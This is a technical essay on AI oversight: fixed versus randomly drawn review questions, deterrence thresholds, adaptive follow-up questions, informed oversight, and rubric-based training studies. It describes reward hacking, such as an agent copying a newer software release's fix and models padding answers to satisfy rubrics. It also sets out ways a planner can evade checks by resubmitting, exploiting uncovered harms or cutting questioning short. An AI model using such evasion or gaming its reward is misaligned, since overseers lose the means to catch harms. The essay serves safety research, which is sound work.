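A bound on the number of errors does not limit how much harm each one does. If every error has a 20% chance of causing an irreparable disaster, the chance that nine errors cause none is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. Its methods essentially try everything and keep what works, and their guarantees typically concern average performance, which can approach perfection even if one early mistake was fatal.

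So the loop protects the overseer only if someone catches each bad plan before anyone carries it out, or can reverse the damage afterward. In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers notice in time at every step except the last, when they can no longer intervene.

Asking for help is one way an agent can avoid having to learn from disasters. In the model that Plaut and colleagues study, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all rounds. It never sees the probabilities, but it can ask a mentor what to do. Without further assumptions, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. But if the mentor's way of deciding comes from a known set with finite Littlestone dimension, the agent can use an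 algorithm that the researchers provide. As the number of rounds grows, the algorithm's total added risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks.

Both results assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's choice there, then for some constant $L$

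$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The agent asks about a situation when it is too far from those it has already asked about. An overseer doing the same would investigate unfamiliar plans in depth and trust the list of questions for familiar ones. But a planner under strong selection pressure tends to find plans that look familiar and differ in the one respect that matters. The assumption allows for this only if $L$ is very large or the measure of distance already reflects what matters.

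Developers can also run the loop as a rehearsal. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes doing this for programming tasks before and during training. An agent looked for ways to earn the reward without solving the task, for example by finding a newer release of the software and copying its fix. It found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their existing precautions did not cover. The developers continued until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any of the tasks. Failures found in rehearsal do no harm, but finding no more of them is reassuring only if the search was at least as strong as the planner's will be.

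Each new question also needs to be checked. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 23 of 100 tasks sampled from one benchmark, and 9 of 112 in another, accepted a wrong solution found by a single attack. A new test counted as a repair only if the correct solution passed it and the wrong one failed. An overseer could likewise keep a new question only if the harmful plan fails it and a known good plan passes.

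### Updating the proxy in small steps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy can ruin what the proxy leaves out. They also studied a version in which the proxy changes. At regular intervals of length $\delta$, a person looks at the state of the world and either switches the robot off or gives it a new proxy.

Regular checks alone guarantee nothing. In the worst case, the robot gains a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ of something in the proxy while destroying $1/\varepsilon$ of something outside it. The loss before the first check has no limit, so the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately, which gains nothing.

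The result improves if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an attribute only to free resources for those in the proxy. The person then chooses attributes by their *sensitivity*,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is how much utility a little more of attribute $i$ adds for each unit of resources it uses. If the proxy covers the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as the person does, then near the current state every efficient gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. By moving resources from things that matter less at the margin to things that matter more, the robot can only help. (The proof also assumes diminishing returns, in the sense that $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex.)

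The robot must not leave that neighborhood before the next check. If it changes the world at a speed below $v$, it can move at most $v\delta$ in the time $\delta$ between checks, so the person needs either a slow robot or frequent checks. Gains then continue until the attributes with the $J+1$ highest sensitivities are equally sensitive.

In the content recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so a proxy of the first two is the right first choice. Utility peaks when all four attributes are equal and so have the same sensitivity, and the designer should then switch the system off. If the designer first checks only when revenue and engagement have reached 7, the whole gain has already been lost.

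For an overseer with missing questions, the most demanding assumption is that the person choosing the proxy can observe every attribute, including those outside the proxy, and compare how much each one matters now. The proxy is incomplete because it has room for only $J$ attributes, not because the person has overlooked something. An owner who has never thought about the cleaner gets no help from checking the vault every hour and adjusting the weights on diamonds and electricity. The result therefore supports small steps and frequent reviews for known concerns, but it doesn't show how to discover unknown ones. The person must also remain able to change the proxy, which Yudkowsky's programmers eventually could not do.

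### Rubrics that change during training

Several groups have tried revising rubrics as a model learns to exploit them. Some of these methods add missing criteria and others correct errors in grading, which Mahmoud and colleagues treated as a separate problem.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find and fill gaps in a rubric during training. At each training step and for each prompt, the method pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. A second model identifies differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. The method then removes duplicates and adds about eight of the new criteria to those that people wrote.

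On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the untrained model won 30.0% of comparisons. Training with the fixed human rubrics raised this to 46.4%. Adding new criteria raised it to 54.0% when the earlier version was the original model and 55.0% when it was the model from just before the update. Part of the gain came from longer answers, since a score that corrects for length rose only from 28.0% to 31.5% and 30.4%, respectively. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric gave 44.4%, slightly worse than the human rubrics alone, so the new criteria seem to have helped because they fitted the particular answers.

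Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why filling gaps should help. The training signal from the rubric differs from the signal from a complete list by at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. This is reassuring when the missing criteria carry little weight, but one missing question about deaths can carry most of the weight.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to search the web and write long, referenced answers. At each training step, a second model compared several of the first model's answers to the same question and wrote criteria for their strengths and weaknesses. Some criteria penalized tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. Without the evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew as training went on.

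To keep the list short, the method drops any new criterion on which all the current answers get the same score, since that criterion no longer affects what the model learns. An overseer should not copy this step. If every plan passes the question about deaths, that may be because the question is on the list, and removing it could let the planner return to plans the question used to block. Shao and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the initial criteria throughout.

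*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of a single revision. It took models partway through training on script writing and continued training them from the same point with either the old rubric or a revised one. The revised rubric's advantage grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, fill gaps in the rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, for instance by naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. They keep the revision only if the bad answer loses credit and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

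The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The original rubrics favored the better answer 70.11% of the time and the revised ones 77.09%. Accuracy rose quickly in the early rounds and then leveled off. The average number of criteria on one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Accuracy reached only 71.69% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing an answer that had them, so concrete failures were much more useful than imagined ones. Training with the revised rubrics also gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures across three models.

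The leveling off is encouraging, but it may have happened partly because the attacking model stopped producing new kinds of attacks. The procedure also relied on a judge to recognize each defect, so a harm the judge didn't recognize would never lead to a repair.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, mainly correct the grading. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything the criterion required. Two judge models still gave credit in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases. Their method scores whether the answer satisfies a criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails and rewrites vague criteria, but by design it doesn't change what they require. Accuracy on a set of medical research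 questions was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with ordinary training under a fixed judge, depending on the model.

A truthful reporter would make most of these corrections unnecessary, but the rewording would still be needed, because a vague question can have a true answer that is useless to an overseer. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, an answer can meet the criterion "considers the patient's location" by remarking that guidelines differ by region, but that remark would not meet the criterion "asks for the patient's location."

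Fan and Yoon also trained a new model from scratch, using the final version of the rubric throughout. It achieved only 5.0% of the full method's gain on one benchmark and 20.7% on another. They ran each setting once, but the result fits their explanation that the revisions helped because they matched the errors the model was making at the time. Likewise, a list of questions built from one planner's failures may give an overseer much less protection when used with a different planner.

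## Drawing the questions at random

A planner that searches against a fixed list can find harms that no question covers and exploit them every time. An overseer can make this unreliable by drawing the questions at random after the planner has committed to a plan. Unlike a secret list, this works even if the planner has access to every question the overseer might ask, because it can't predict which ones will be drawn.

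### Eight questions out of forty

Suppose the factory's 100,000 harmful plans fall into 40 kinds instead of ten, with 2,500 plans of each kind. The overseer has written one question for each kind of harm but has time to ask only eight about any plan. If the overseer always asks the same eight, the planner can use the other 32 harms without being asked about them. If the overseer draws eight at random for each plan, the chance of asking about any given harm is 8 in 40 (0.2).

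Fixed and randomly drawn questions work equally well against a planner that ignores them. Without any questions, the best of the million plans is harmful 93.5% of the time. Either method catches a fifth of those cases, so if the planner gets only one submission, a harmful plan goes through about 75% of the time. But a planner that searches against the fixed list proposes the best plan that passes it, which is harmful about 92% of the time. It can't do this when the questions are drawn at random, because every harmful plan has the same risk of rejection.

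One harm may also change the answers to several questions. Suppose the overseer draws $k$ questions from a pool of $M$, and the harm would show up in the answers to $d$ of them. It escapes only if all $k$ questions come from the other $M-d$, so

$$P(\text{escape})=\binom{M-d}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}.$$

With eight questions from a pool of 40, the chances are:

| Questions that would reveal the harm | Chance that it escapes |
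|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.08 |

Overlapping questions are therefore useful. A pool that covers several effects of a poisoned river gives the overseer several chances to notice it.

A fixed set of eight questions from the same pool would also catch most harms that any one of ten questions in the pool could reveal. But if there were 1,000 such harms, a typical set of eight would miss about 76 of them. The planner could rely on any of those going undetected, which it could not do if the questions were drawn afresh each time.

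The first row of the table shows the limit of the method. If no question in the pool would reveal a harm, no draw will reveal it. For example, if all hundred questions in the pool are about the diamond and the camera, the owner will never ask about the cleaner.

A plan that combines harms is easier to catch. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies the same effect in applicants who fake several credentials. If an audit exposes credential $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, the applicant's chance of getting caught is $1-\prod_j(1-p_j)$. For three harms at 0.2 each, this gives 0.49. The overseer's chance of catching the plan is slightly higher, 0.50, because the eight questions are all different.

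### When a harm stops paying

A modest chance of rejection can be enough to deter a planner from proposing a harmful plan if rejection also means losing the value of a harmless one. Suppose a harmless plan saves $4 million, a harmful version saves $5 million, and a rejected plan saves nothing. If the overseer catches the harm with probability 0.2, the harmful version saves $0.8\times5=4$ million on average, which is no better than the harmless one.

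More generally, let $g$ be the extra gain from a harm that escapes, $F$ the loss from a rejection compared with submitting the harmless plan, and $q$ the chance that the overseer asks the question that reveals the harm. The harm stops paying when

$$(1-q)\,g-qF\le 0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q\ge\frac{g}{g+F}.$$

In the example, $g=1$ and $F=4$, so the threshold is 0.2. Drawing eight questions at random from the pool of 40 meets it exactly. This deters all 40 harms, provided the planner chooses the harmless plan when it is worth the same as a harmful one. A ninth question would make the harmless plan strictly better.

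Six questions drawn at random catch each harm with probability 0.15, so the harmful version of a plan still saves $4.25 million on average, and the planner still chooses it. Suppose the owner submits 40 such plans, one for each part of the factory, and each part allows a different harm. If the six questions are random, the planner chooses the harmful version of all 40. If they are fixed, it chooses the harmless version of the six plans they cover and the harmful version of the other 34.

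The overseer asks its questions before anyone carries out a plan, so random questions still stop about six of the 40 harmful plans. The other 34 or so go ahead under either method. The fixed list's advantage is that the owner gets six harmless plans instead of six rejections.

The overseer can do much better by drawing the six questions from a smaller pool. If the pool is always the same 30 questions, each has a 0.2 chance of being asked, which deters the 30 harms they cover but not the other ten. In general, $k$ questions can deter up to $k(g+F)/g$ harms, or $5k$ in this example.

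*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) finds the same kind of rule for tax audits. If a firm caught underpaying owes $\pi$ times the tax it evaded, an audit probability of $1/\pi$ is just enough to deter evasion. Audits are costly, so the best policy audits each class of reports with exactly that probability or not at all. With $\pi=5$, the threshold is again 0.2.

The chance of detection needed to deter a shortcut depends on what the planner gains from it, not on how much damage it does. If the shortcut saved $16 million instead of $1 million, the chance would have to be 0.8. In theory, a small chance is enough to deter a shortcut that could kill a thousand people but saves very little. In practice, the planner may misjudge the odds, and a draw of eight questions from 40 misses any particular question four times out of five. The overseer should therefore always ask about the worst harms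 and draw only the other questions at random.

### When to announce the questions

The economist Edward Lazear studied the choice between random and announced checks in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004). He starts with a city that has $Z$ miles of road and $G$ police officers, each able to watch one mile. Drivers gain $V$ from speeding on a mile and pay a fine of $K$ if an officer is there. Lazear asks whether the city should announce where the officers are.

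If it keeps their positions secret, the expected fine is $KG/Z$ per mile. Drivers speed everywhere if this is below $V$ and nowhere if it is above. If the city announces the positions, drivers obey the law on the $G$ miles with an officer and speed on all the others, as long as $V<K$. Announcing is therefore better when

$$\frac{KG}{Z}<V<K .$$

In his tax version, the fine includes repaying the tax saved, so $K$ corresponds to $g+F$ and $V$ to $g$. The left-hand inequality then means the chance of getting caught is below $g/(g+F)$, as it is with six questions drawn from 40.

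Lazear published a later version as *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). In both, his main interest is school tests, where some topics take more effort to learn than others. One example has 100 topics, ten questions and a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer, and the cost of learning a topic lies between 0 and 1. A student who knows the questions learns each tested topic that costs less than 0.5. A student who knows only that any topic may come up faces an expected penalty of 0.05 per topic, and learns those that cost less than that. The average number of topics learned depends on how the costs are spread:

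| Cost of learning | Questions announced | Any topic may come up |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly low (density $2-2V$) | 7.5 | 9.75 |
| Mostly high (density $2V$) | 2.5 | 0.25 |

Lazear uses this to explain why young children often get a list of the ten words in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may learn only the general subject of an exam. For an overseer, a topic that is hard to learn corresponds to a harm that the planner gains a lot from causing. Drawing questions at random works best when the planner gains little from most harms.

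Announced checks can also work when the choice of whom to check is arbitrary. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) gives an example with 100 people, half of whom would commit a crime unless they were certain to get caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to get caught, so 50 people commit crimes. Now suppose that half of the people inclined to crime have brown eyes and half have blue, and the same is true of everyone else. If the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only the 25 blue-eyed people inclined to crime commit one.

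This works because people can't easily change their eye color. As Eeckhout and colleagues point out, crackdowns are effective only if criminals can't readily move to the group that the police ignore. A planner can often switch to a harm that the questions don't cover. If a single plan could use any of the 40 harms, announcing questions about six of them would lead the planner to one of the other 34. The six fixed questions were useful in the factory with 40 parts only because each part allowed a different harm.

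### Uncertainty as a deterrent

In 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of their subject the examiners would test, so that they would prepare all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when this kind of uncertainty works. Unlike Lazear's examiner, who can test only some of the topics, the employer in the paper's model can measure all the work and may still gain by being unclear about how it will count.

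Their worker has two tasks, one of which costs $\lambda$ times as much effort as the other. Only the worker knows which is which. The employer wants effort on both, but if they pay equally, the worker does only the easier one. So the employer offers a random contract: after the work is done, a coin toss decides which task pays at the full rate $\beta$ and which pays only $k\beta$, where $k$ is below 1. (This $k$ is a pay ratio, not a number of questions.) A worker who dislikes risk will put some effort into each task as insurance. If the worker does both, the gap between the efforts is

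$$e_{\text{easy}}-e_{\text{hard}}=\frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda},$$

where $r$ measures how much the worker dislikes risk.

Suppose the hard task takes 25% more effort than the easy one, the full rate is 1, and the other task pays nothing. With $r=4$, the worker puts 0.23 units of effort into the easy task and 0.17 into the hard one. With $r=1$, the split is 0.32 and 0.10. Once $r$ falls to about 0.5, the worker ignores the hard task.

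A planner that maximizes its expected payoff has $r=0$, so it treats the coin toss as if both tasks paid the average rate and does only the easy one. Ederer and colleagues also prove that a clear contract is better for the employer if the worker is not risk-averse enough, if the employer knows which task is easier, or if balanced effort is not valuable enough. The random contract then costs more than it is worth, because the worker demands extra pay for the risk.

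The deterrence formula applies even to a planner that is indifferent to risk, because a rejection takes away the whole plan's payoff and so lowers the average payoff. The overseer of such a planner has to rely on that loss, since unpredictability alone will not change the planner's choice.

### When a rejection costs nothing

A company that could lose a $4 million project has a reason to be careful, but a search algorithm may lose only the fraction of a second it took to submit the plan. That loss is effectively zero, so $F=0$ and the threshold $g/(g+F)$ is 1. A question then deters the planner only if the overseer is certain to ask it. An overseer who asks $k$ questions can therefore protect a pool of at most $k$, which means asking the same questions every time.

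If the planner can resubmit the same plan and the overseer draws new questions each time, the protection disappears quickly. A harm that only one question would reveal gets through within $r$ tries with probability

$$1-0.2^{\,r},$$

which is 0.8 for one try, 0.96 for two and 0.992 for three. Overlapping questions only delay this. A harm that ten of the 40 questions would reveal has an 8% chance on the first try but over 90% within 30 tries.

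Keeping the same eight questions for every retry would make them a fixed list. Allowing each plan only one try doesn't solve the problem either if the planner can submit as many different plans as it likes, because the random draws would still let through about 80,000 of the 100,000 harmful plans, as many as a fixed list of eight does. If the planner submits its plans in order of payoff, starting with the highest, the first to pass is again harmful about 92% of the time.

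The same limit applies to systems that generate many answers and submit one that a checker accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the case where the system picks at random among the accepted answers. Let $a$ be the chance that a single answer is both correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted at all. With $N$ answers, the chance of submitting a correct one is

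$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

More answers make the checker more likely to accept one, but they can't raise the result above $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the factory, harmless plans always pass and harmful ones pass 80% of the time, so $a=0.9$, $s=0.98$ and the ceiling is about 92%. Even if payoff played no part in the choice, about 8% of the chosen plans would be harmful, no matter how many the planner submitted.

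*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a system that keeps trying until an imperfect test accepts its answer. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is one the system can rarely solve, so an answer accepted later is more likely to be wrong. An overseer should likewise trust a plan less if it comes after many rejections.

Drug makers can misuse retries in the same way. Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) describes how some laboratories responded to a failed test only by repeating it until the product passed, a practice known as "testing into compliance". The US Food and Drug Administration requires an investigation after every failed result. According to its current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), this applies even if the manufacturer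 rejects the batch, because the cause may have affected other batches or products.

An overseer with a truthful reporter has even more reason to investigate, since a bad answer can't be a laboratory error. The overseer could stop the search after the first rejection and find out why the planner favored that plan. This deters only a planner that takes the consequences of rejection into account. A brute-force search that ranks plans by payoff alone will submit the same plan regardless. Against such a planner, the questions serve only to filter out harmful plans, and they miss four out of five.

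### Random questions during training

In training, a rejection does affect the planner, because a low reward makes it less likely to produce similar plans. But training favors whatever earns the most reward on average across the whole pool of questions, so drawing questions at random may help less than this effect suggests.

Take a reward that adds up points, as in rubric-based training. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the answer to question $j$ is good and 0 otherwise, and let $w_j$ be its weight. If the overseer draws $k$ of the $M$ questions, each has a chance of $k/M$ of counting, so the expected reward is

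$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j\ \text{drawn}}w_js_j\Big]=\frac{k}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_js_j .$$

This is the reward for the whole pool multiplied by a constant, so the same plans come out best.

With a veto, a plan instead earns 1 if all the drawn questions get good answers and 0 otherwise. If $b$ questions in the pool would get bad answers, the expected reward is the earlier escape probability with $b$ in place of $d$. For eight questions drawn from 40, it is 1 with no bad answers, 0.8 with one and 0.64 with two. This expected reward is also a fixed score, and it is highest for plans that would pass the entire pool.

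With enough training, the whole pool acts as a fixed list. This is still an improvement if the overseer can ask only eight questions per plan, because the planner learns to satisfy all 40. But the planner is never penalized for a harm that no question in the pool would reveal.

The average penalty may not fully describe how a model learns from a limited number of examples. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* assumes that applicants calculate their expected gains, so the chance of detection and the size of the penalty affect behavior only through their product. A 10% chance of losing ten points should therefore deter them as much as a certain loss of one. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding random audits to language model training. Each audit checked an answer against a better measure of quality than the ordinary reward, and the model could be fined some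 of its reward.

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones when the expected fine was held constant. Each tenfold increase in the audit probability raised the model's win rate, as scored by a judge, by 3.9 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 6.5). The experiment used one pairing of models and audited quality rather than harm. Still, it suggests that an overseer who trains a planner with random questions should ask often, even if that means a smaller penalty for each bad answer.

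### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of drawing questions at random during training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, whose rubrics averaged about 30 and 27 criteria respectively. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and provided the reward. Every 20 steps, the researchers gave the model prompts from benchmarks outside the training data, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers.

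They first trained the models with every criterion counting at every step. On HealthBench-Hard, the largest model's score from the strong judge rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the cheap judge kept climbing to 72%. On ResearchQA, the score from the strong judge peaked at 67.5% and had fallen by 21.5 points by step 600. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

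Rubric Dropout leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step, but always keeps at least three. The training method compares 16 answers to the same prompt, so all 16 face the same criteria, and a new draw follows at the next step. Evaluation always uses the full rubric. For the largest model, the strong judge's scores, in percent, were:

| Criteria left out | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late |
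|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600. Dropout did little to raise the best score a model reached, but it slowed, though did not stop, the decline that followed. On ResearchQA, the model trained with half the criteria at a time still lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. When the researchers continued training to two full passes through the data, that model kept its lead over the ordinary one.

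Leaving out more criteria was not always better. In medicine, dropping 60% of them gave a score of 27.7% late in training, slightly below the score from ordinary training, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Another method, which gave more weight to the criteria on which the current answers differed most, scored even lower, at 27.0%.

The result for science is more convincing than the one for medicine. Yang and colleagues did only one training run in nearly every setting, but they trained the medium-sized model in medicine twice with half the criteria dropped. Its late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% for ordinary training, so one run showed a clear gain and the other none. The 3.1-point difference between those runs is larger than the gain of about 2 points for the largest model in medicine, but much smaller than the 7-point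 gain in science.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about an overseer with a truthful reporter, because it mainly measures how often a fallible judge gives too much credit, which a truthful reporter would not do. At step 600 in science, the cheap judge accepted 89.5% of criteria for the ordinarily trained model and 88.3% for the one trained with half the criteria dropped. The strong judge accepted 46.0% and 53.4%, respectively. Dropout therefore barely changed how many criteria appeared to be met, but increased how many were actually met.

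The experiment also could not detect faults that no criterion covers, such as those Mahmoud and colleagues found, because both judges graded against a checklist. Dropout adds no criteria, and *RubricArmor* notes that dropout does not fix defects in the rubric itself.

If the expected reward stays the same, why does dropout help at all? Yang and colleagues suggest that the answer is noise. Suppose one answer beats the others by 10 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of ten. With every criterion counting, both lead by 10. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both lead by 5 on average, but the first lead is either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5. The second has a standard deviation of only about 1.6. In general, if an answer leads by $\delta_j$ on criterion $j$ and each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance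 of its total lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\delta_j^2 .$$

Noise slows learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should be learned more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The calculation also leaves out a later step in which the training method divides the leads by the spread of the scores, which changes with the draw.

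The same noise would also slow down learning good behavior that depends on a single criterion, such as telling the parents of a sick baby to see a doctor immediately. Yang and colleagues mention a version that never drops certain criteria, but they did not test it. An overseer would want to always keep the questions about deaths.

Dropout also works less well when several criteria test nearly the same thing. One medical rubric had three criteria about how rare a certain elbow injury becomes after the age of five. If each has a 50% chance of dropping out, all three drop out together only 12.5% of the time, so a trick that satisfies them still earns some reward in most rounds. Yang and colleagues therefore tried *block dropout*, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a whole. It raised the strong judge's late score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over dropping criteria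 separately, in all six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain came from the setting with two runs of each kind, where the comparison used the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs.

An overseer who gets true answers should do the opposite and keep similar questions separate. This makes it less likely that a random draw leaves out all of them and lets through a harm that only they would reveal. With a fallible judge, the same omission is useful because it stops a trick from earning reward on those questions, so the overseer wants it to be more likely.

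## When questions depend on the plan, and plans on earlier verdicts

An overseer can choose some questions after seeing the plan. Each true answer can suggest what to ask next, so a short review can cover much more than an equally short list of questions fixed in advance.

### Ten questions instead of 1,023

Suppose a factory's wastewater flows through a network of sewers. A valve at each junction sends the water left or right, and every route passes through ten junctions. At the last junction on each route, one pipe leads to the treatment plant and the other to the river. The plan sets every valve in the network, and the overseer can ask about one valve at a time.

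If the overseer starts with the first valve and then always asks about the valve the water reaches next, ten questions reveal where the water ends up. A fixed list has to include every valve the water might reach, which means one at the first stage, two at the second, four at the third, and so on:

$$1+2+4+\dots+512=2^{10}-1=1{,}023 .$$

A fixed list of ten valves can follow at most one of the 512 routes all the way to its last junction.

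The saving depends on how the overseer words the questions. "Which way does the water turn at the third junction it reaches?" fits every route, so a fixed list of ten such questions would work just as well. The single question "Does any waste reach the river?" would be enough. Follow-up questions help most when the overseer could not have thought of them before hearing the previous answer. An overseer who has never heard of the sewers can't list a question about them in advance, but can ask where the waste goes, hear that it enters an old sewer, and ask where the sewer leads.

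*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang and Zollo, 2025) presents a way for a language model to choose questions as it goes. The model simulates possible answers, estimates how much each question would reduce its uncertainty, and asks the most informative one. This consistently beat the methods it was compared with in twenty questions, opinion polling and student assessment. But none of these tests included optimization against the questioner. A planner's best plan may have won because the questions don't detect its harm, whereas the hidden object in twenty questions wasn't selected for being hard to guess.

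### Asking why

Follow-up questions can also trace how something came about. In Christiano and colleagues' strawberry test, the overseer uses a chain of such questions to check whether a fruit has an ordinary ancestry. The overseer asks why the camera shows a strawberry, and the reporter answers that there is one on the plate. When asked why it is there, the reporter answers that somebody picked it from a strawberry plant. That plant grew from the seed of another, and so on back to plants older than the AI's first unusual action.

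If the AI built the strawberry from scratch, the chain ends early, perhaps with the answer that the atoms came together by chance. The overseer can then tell that the ordinary story is false.

This works because, when something abnormal has happened, things seldom still look normal unless someone has made them look that way. If a video has replaced a person, it could show almost anything, and it shows the person's ordinary day only because someone made it do so. A true answer to "Why does this look the same as yesterday?" therefore has to differ from the ordinary one.

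In the vault, asking why the diamond is still there would reveal that the plan fills the room with nitrogen. Many overseers would then think of the cleaner, but they would still have to ask what else the nitrogen does, because the questions cover only what keeps the diamond there, and the cleaner's death is a separate effect of the nitrogen. If the plan also saves money by dumping chemicals in the river, and the dumping has nothing to do with the diamond's safety, tracing the diamond's history would never reveal it.

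### A predictable questioner

Suppose the overseer chooses follow-up questions by a rule $r$, so that the next question depends on the questions and answers so far:

$$q_{i+1}=r(q_1,a_1,\dots,q_i,a_i).$$

The first question is the same for every plan. Its true answer depends only on the plan and determines the second question, and so on until the verdict. The rule therefore sorts all possible plans into a passing set $A_r$ and a failing set before anyone proposes a plan. A planner that can predict the rule searches $A_r$ for the plan with the highest payoff, just as it would with a fixed list of questions.

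The new target can still be much harder to exploit. In the factory example with eight questions and ten kinds of harm, 20,000 harmful plans pass. If follow-up questions caught 90% of them, the chance that the best passing plan is harmful would fall from 68% to about 16%. A random passing plan would have only a 0.2% chance of being harmful, but the planner would still be choosing from passing plans that include 2,000 harmful ones the follow-up questions don't expose.

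Plans that end the questioning early are particularly dangerous. Suppose the overseer asks about valves only if the waste leaves the factory by pipe. A plan to truck the waste away and dump it in the river would then face no further questions about the waste.

A human overseer's follow-up questions are harder to predict than those chosen by a written rule, but a planner that can resubmit without limit doesn't need to predict them. Choosing some follow-up questions at random makes a written rule less predictable, with the same benefits and limits as drawing questions at random from a list.

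### Knowing what the planner knows

Suppose the planner has information about an unmapped tunnel from the treatment plant to the river. An overseer who follows the water on the map stops at the treatment plant. Every answer the overseer gets is true. Asking "Where does the water go from there?" would expose the tunnel, but the overseer has no reason to ask.

As a remedy, Christiano proposes making sure the overseer knows everything the planner knows about how good a plan is, which he calls *informed oversight*. Suppose such an overseer scores each plan by how good they expect it to be, and the planner picks plan $a$ over plan $b$ because $a$ scores higher. The overseer then believes $a$ is better, even after considering everything the planner knows, and anyone who trusts the overseer's judgment over the planner's should agree. The planner has no private knowledge it could use to find a plan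 that only seems better.

A truthful reporter alone doesn't achieve this, because it answers only what the overseer asks. The overseer also needs a way to learn which of the planner's facts matter.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to make the condition precise and calls it *ascription universality*. His definition compares the beliefs of a question-answering system, which could be the overseer with its tools, with those of another computation, such as the planner. The system's beliefs are the answers it gives. The other computation may not answer questions, so an observer infers its beliefs from what it does. For example, an observer might infer from a chess program's moves that it values a pawn at three moves' worth of time.

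Write $\mathbb E^{O}[X]$ for the overseer's estimate of some quantity $X$, $\mathbb E^{P}[X]$ for the planner's, and $\mathbb E[X]$ for that of an outsider who is deciding whom to trust. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the planner's if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

$$\mathbb E\big[X\mid\Phi(\mathbb E^{O},\mathbb E^{P})\big]=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E^{O}[X]\mid\Phi(\mathbb E^{O},\mathbb E^{P})\big].$$

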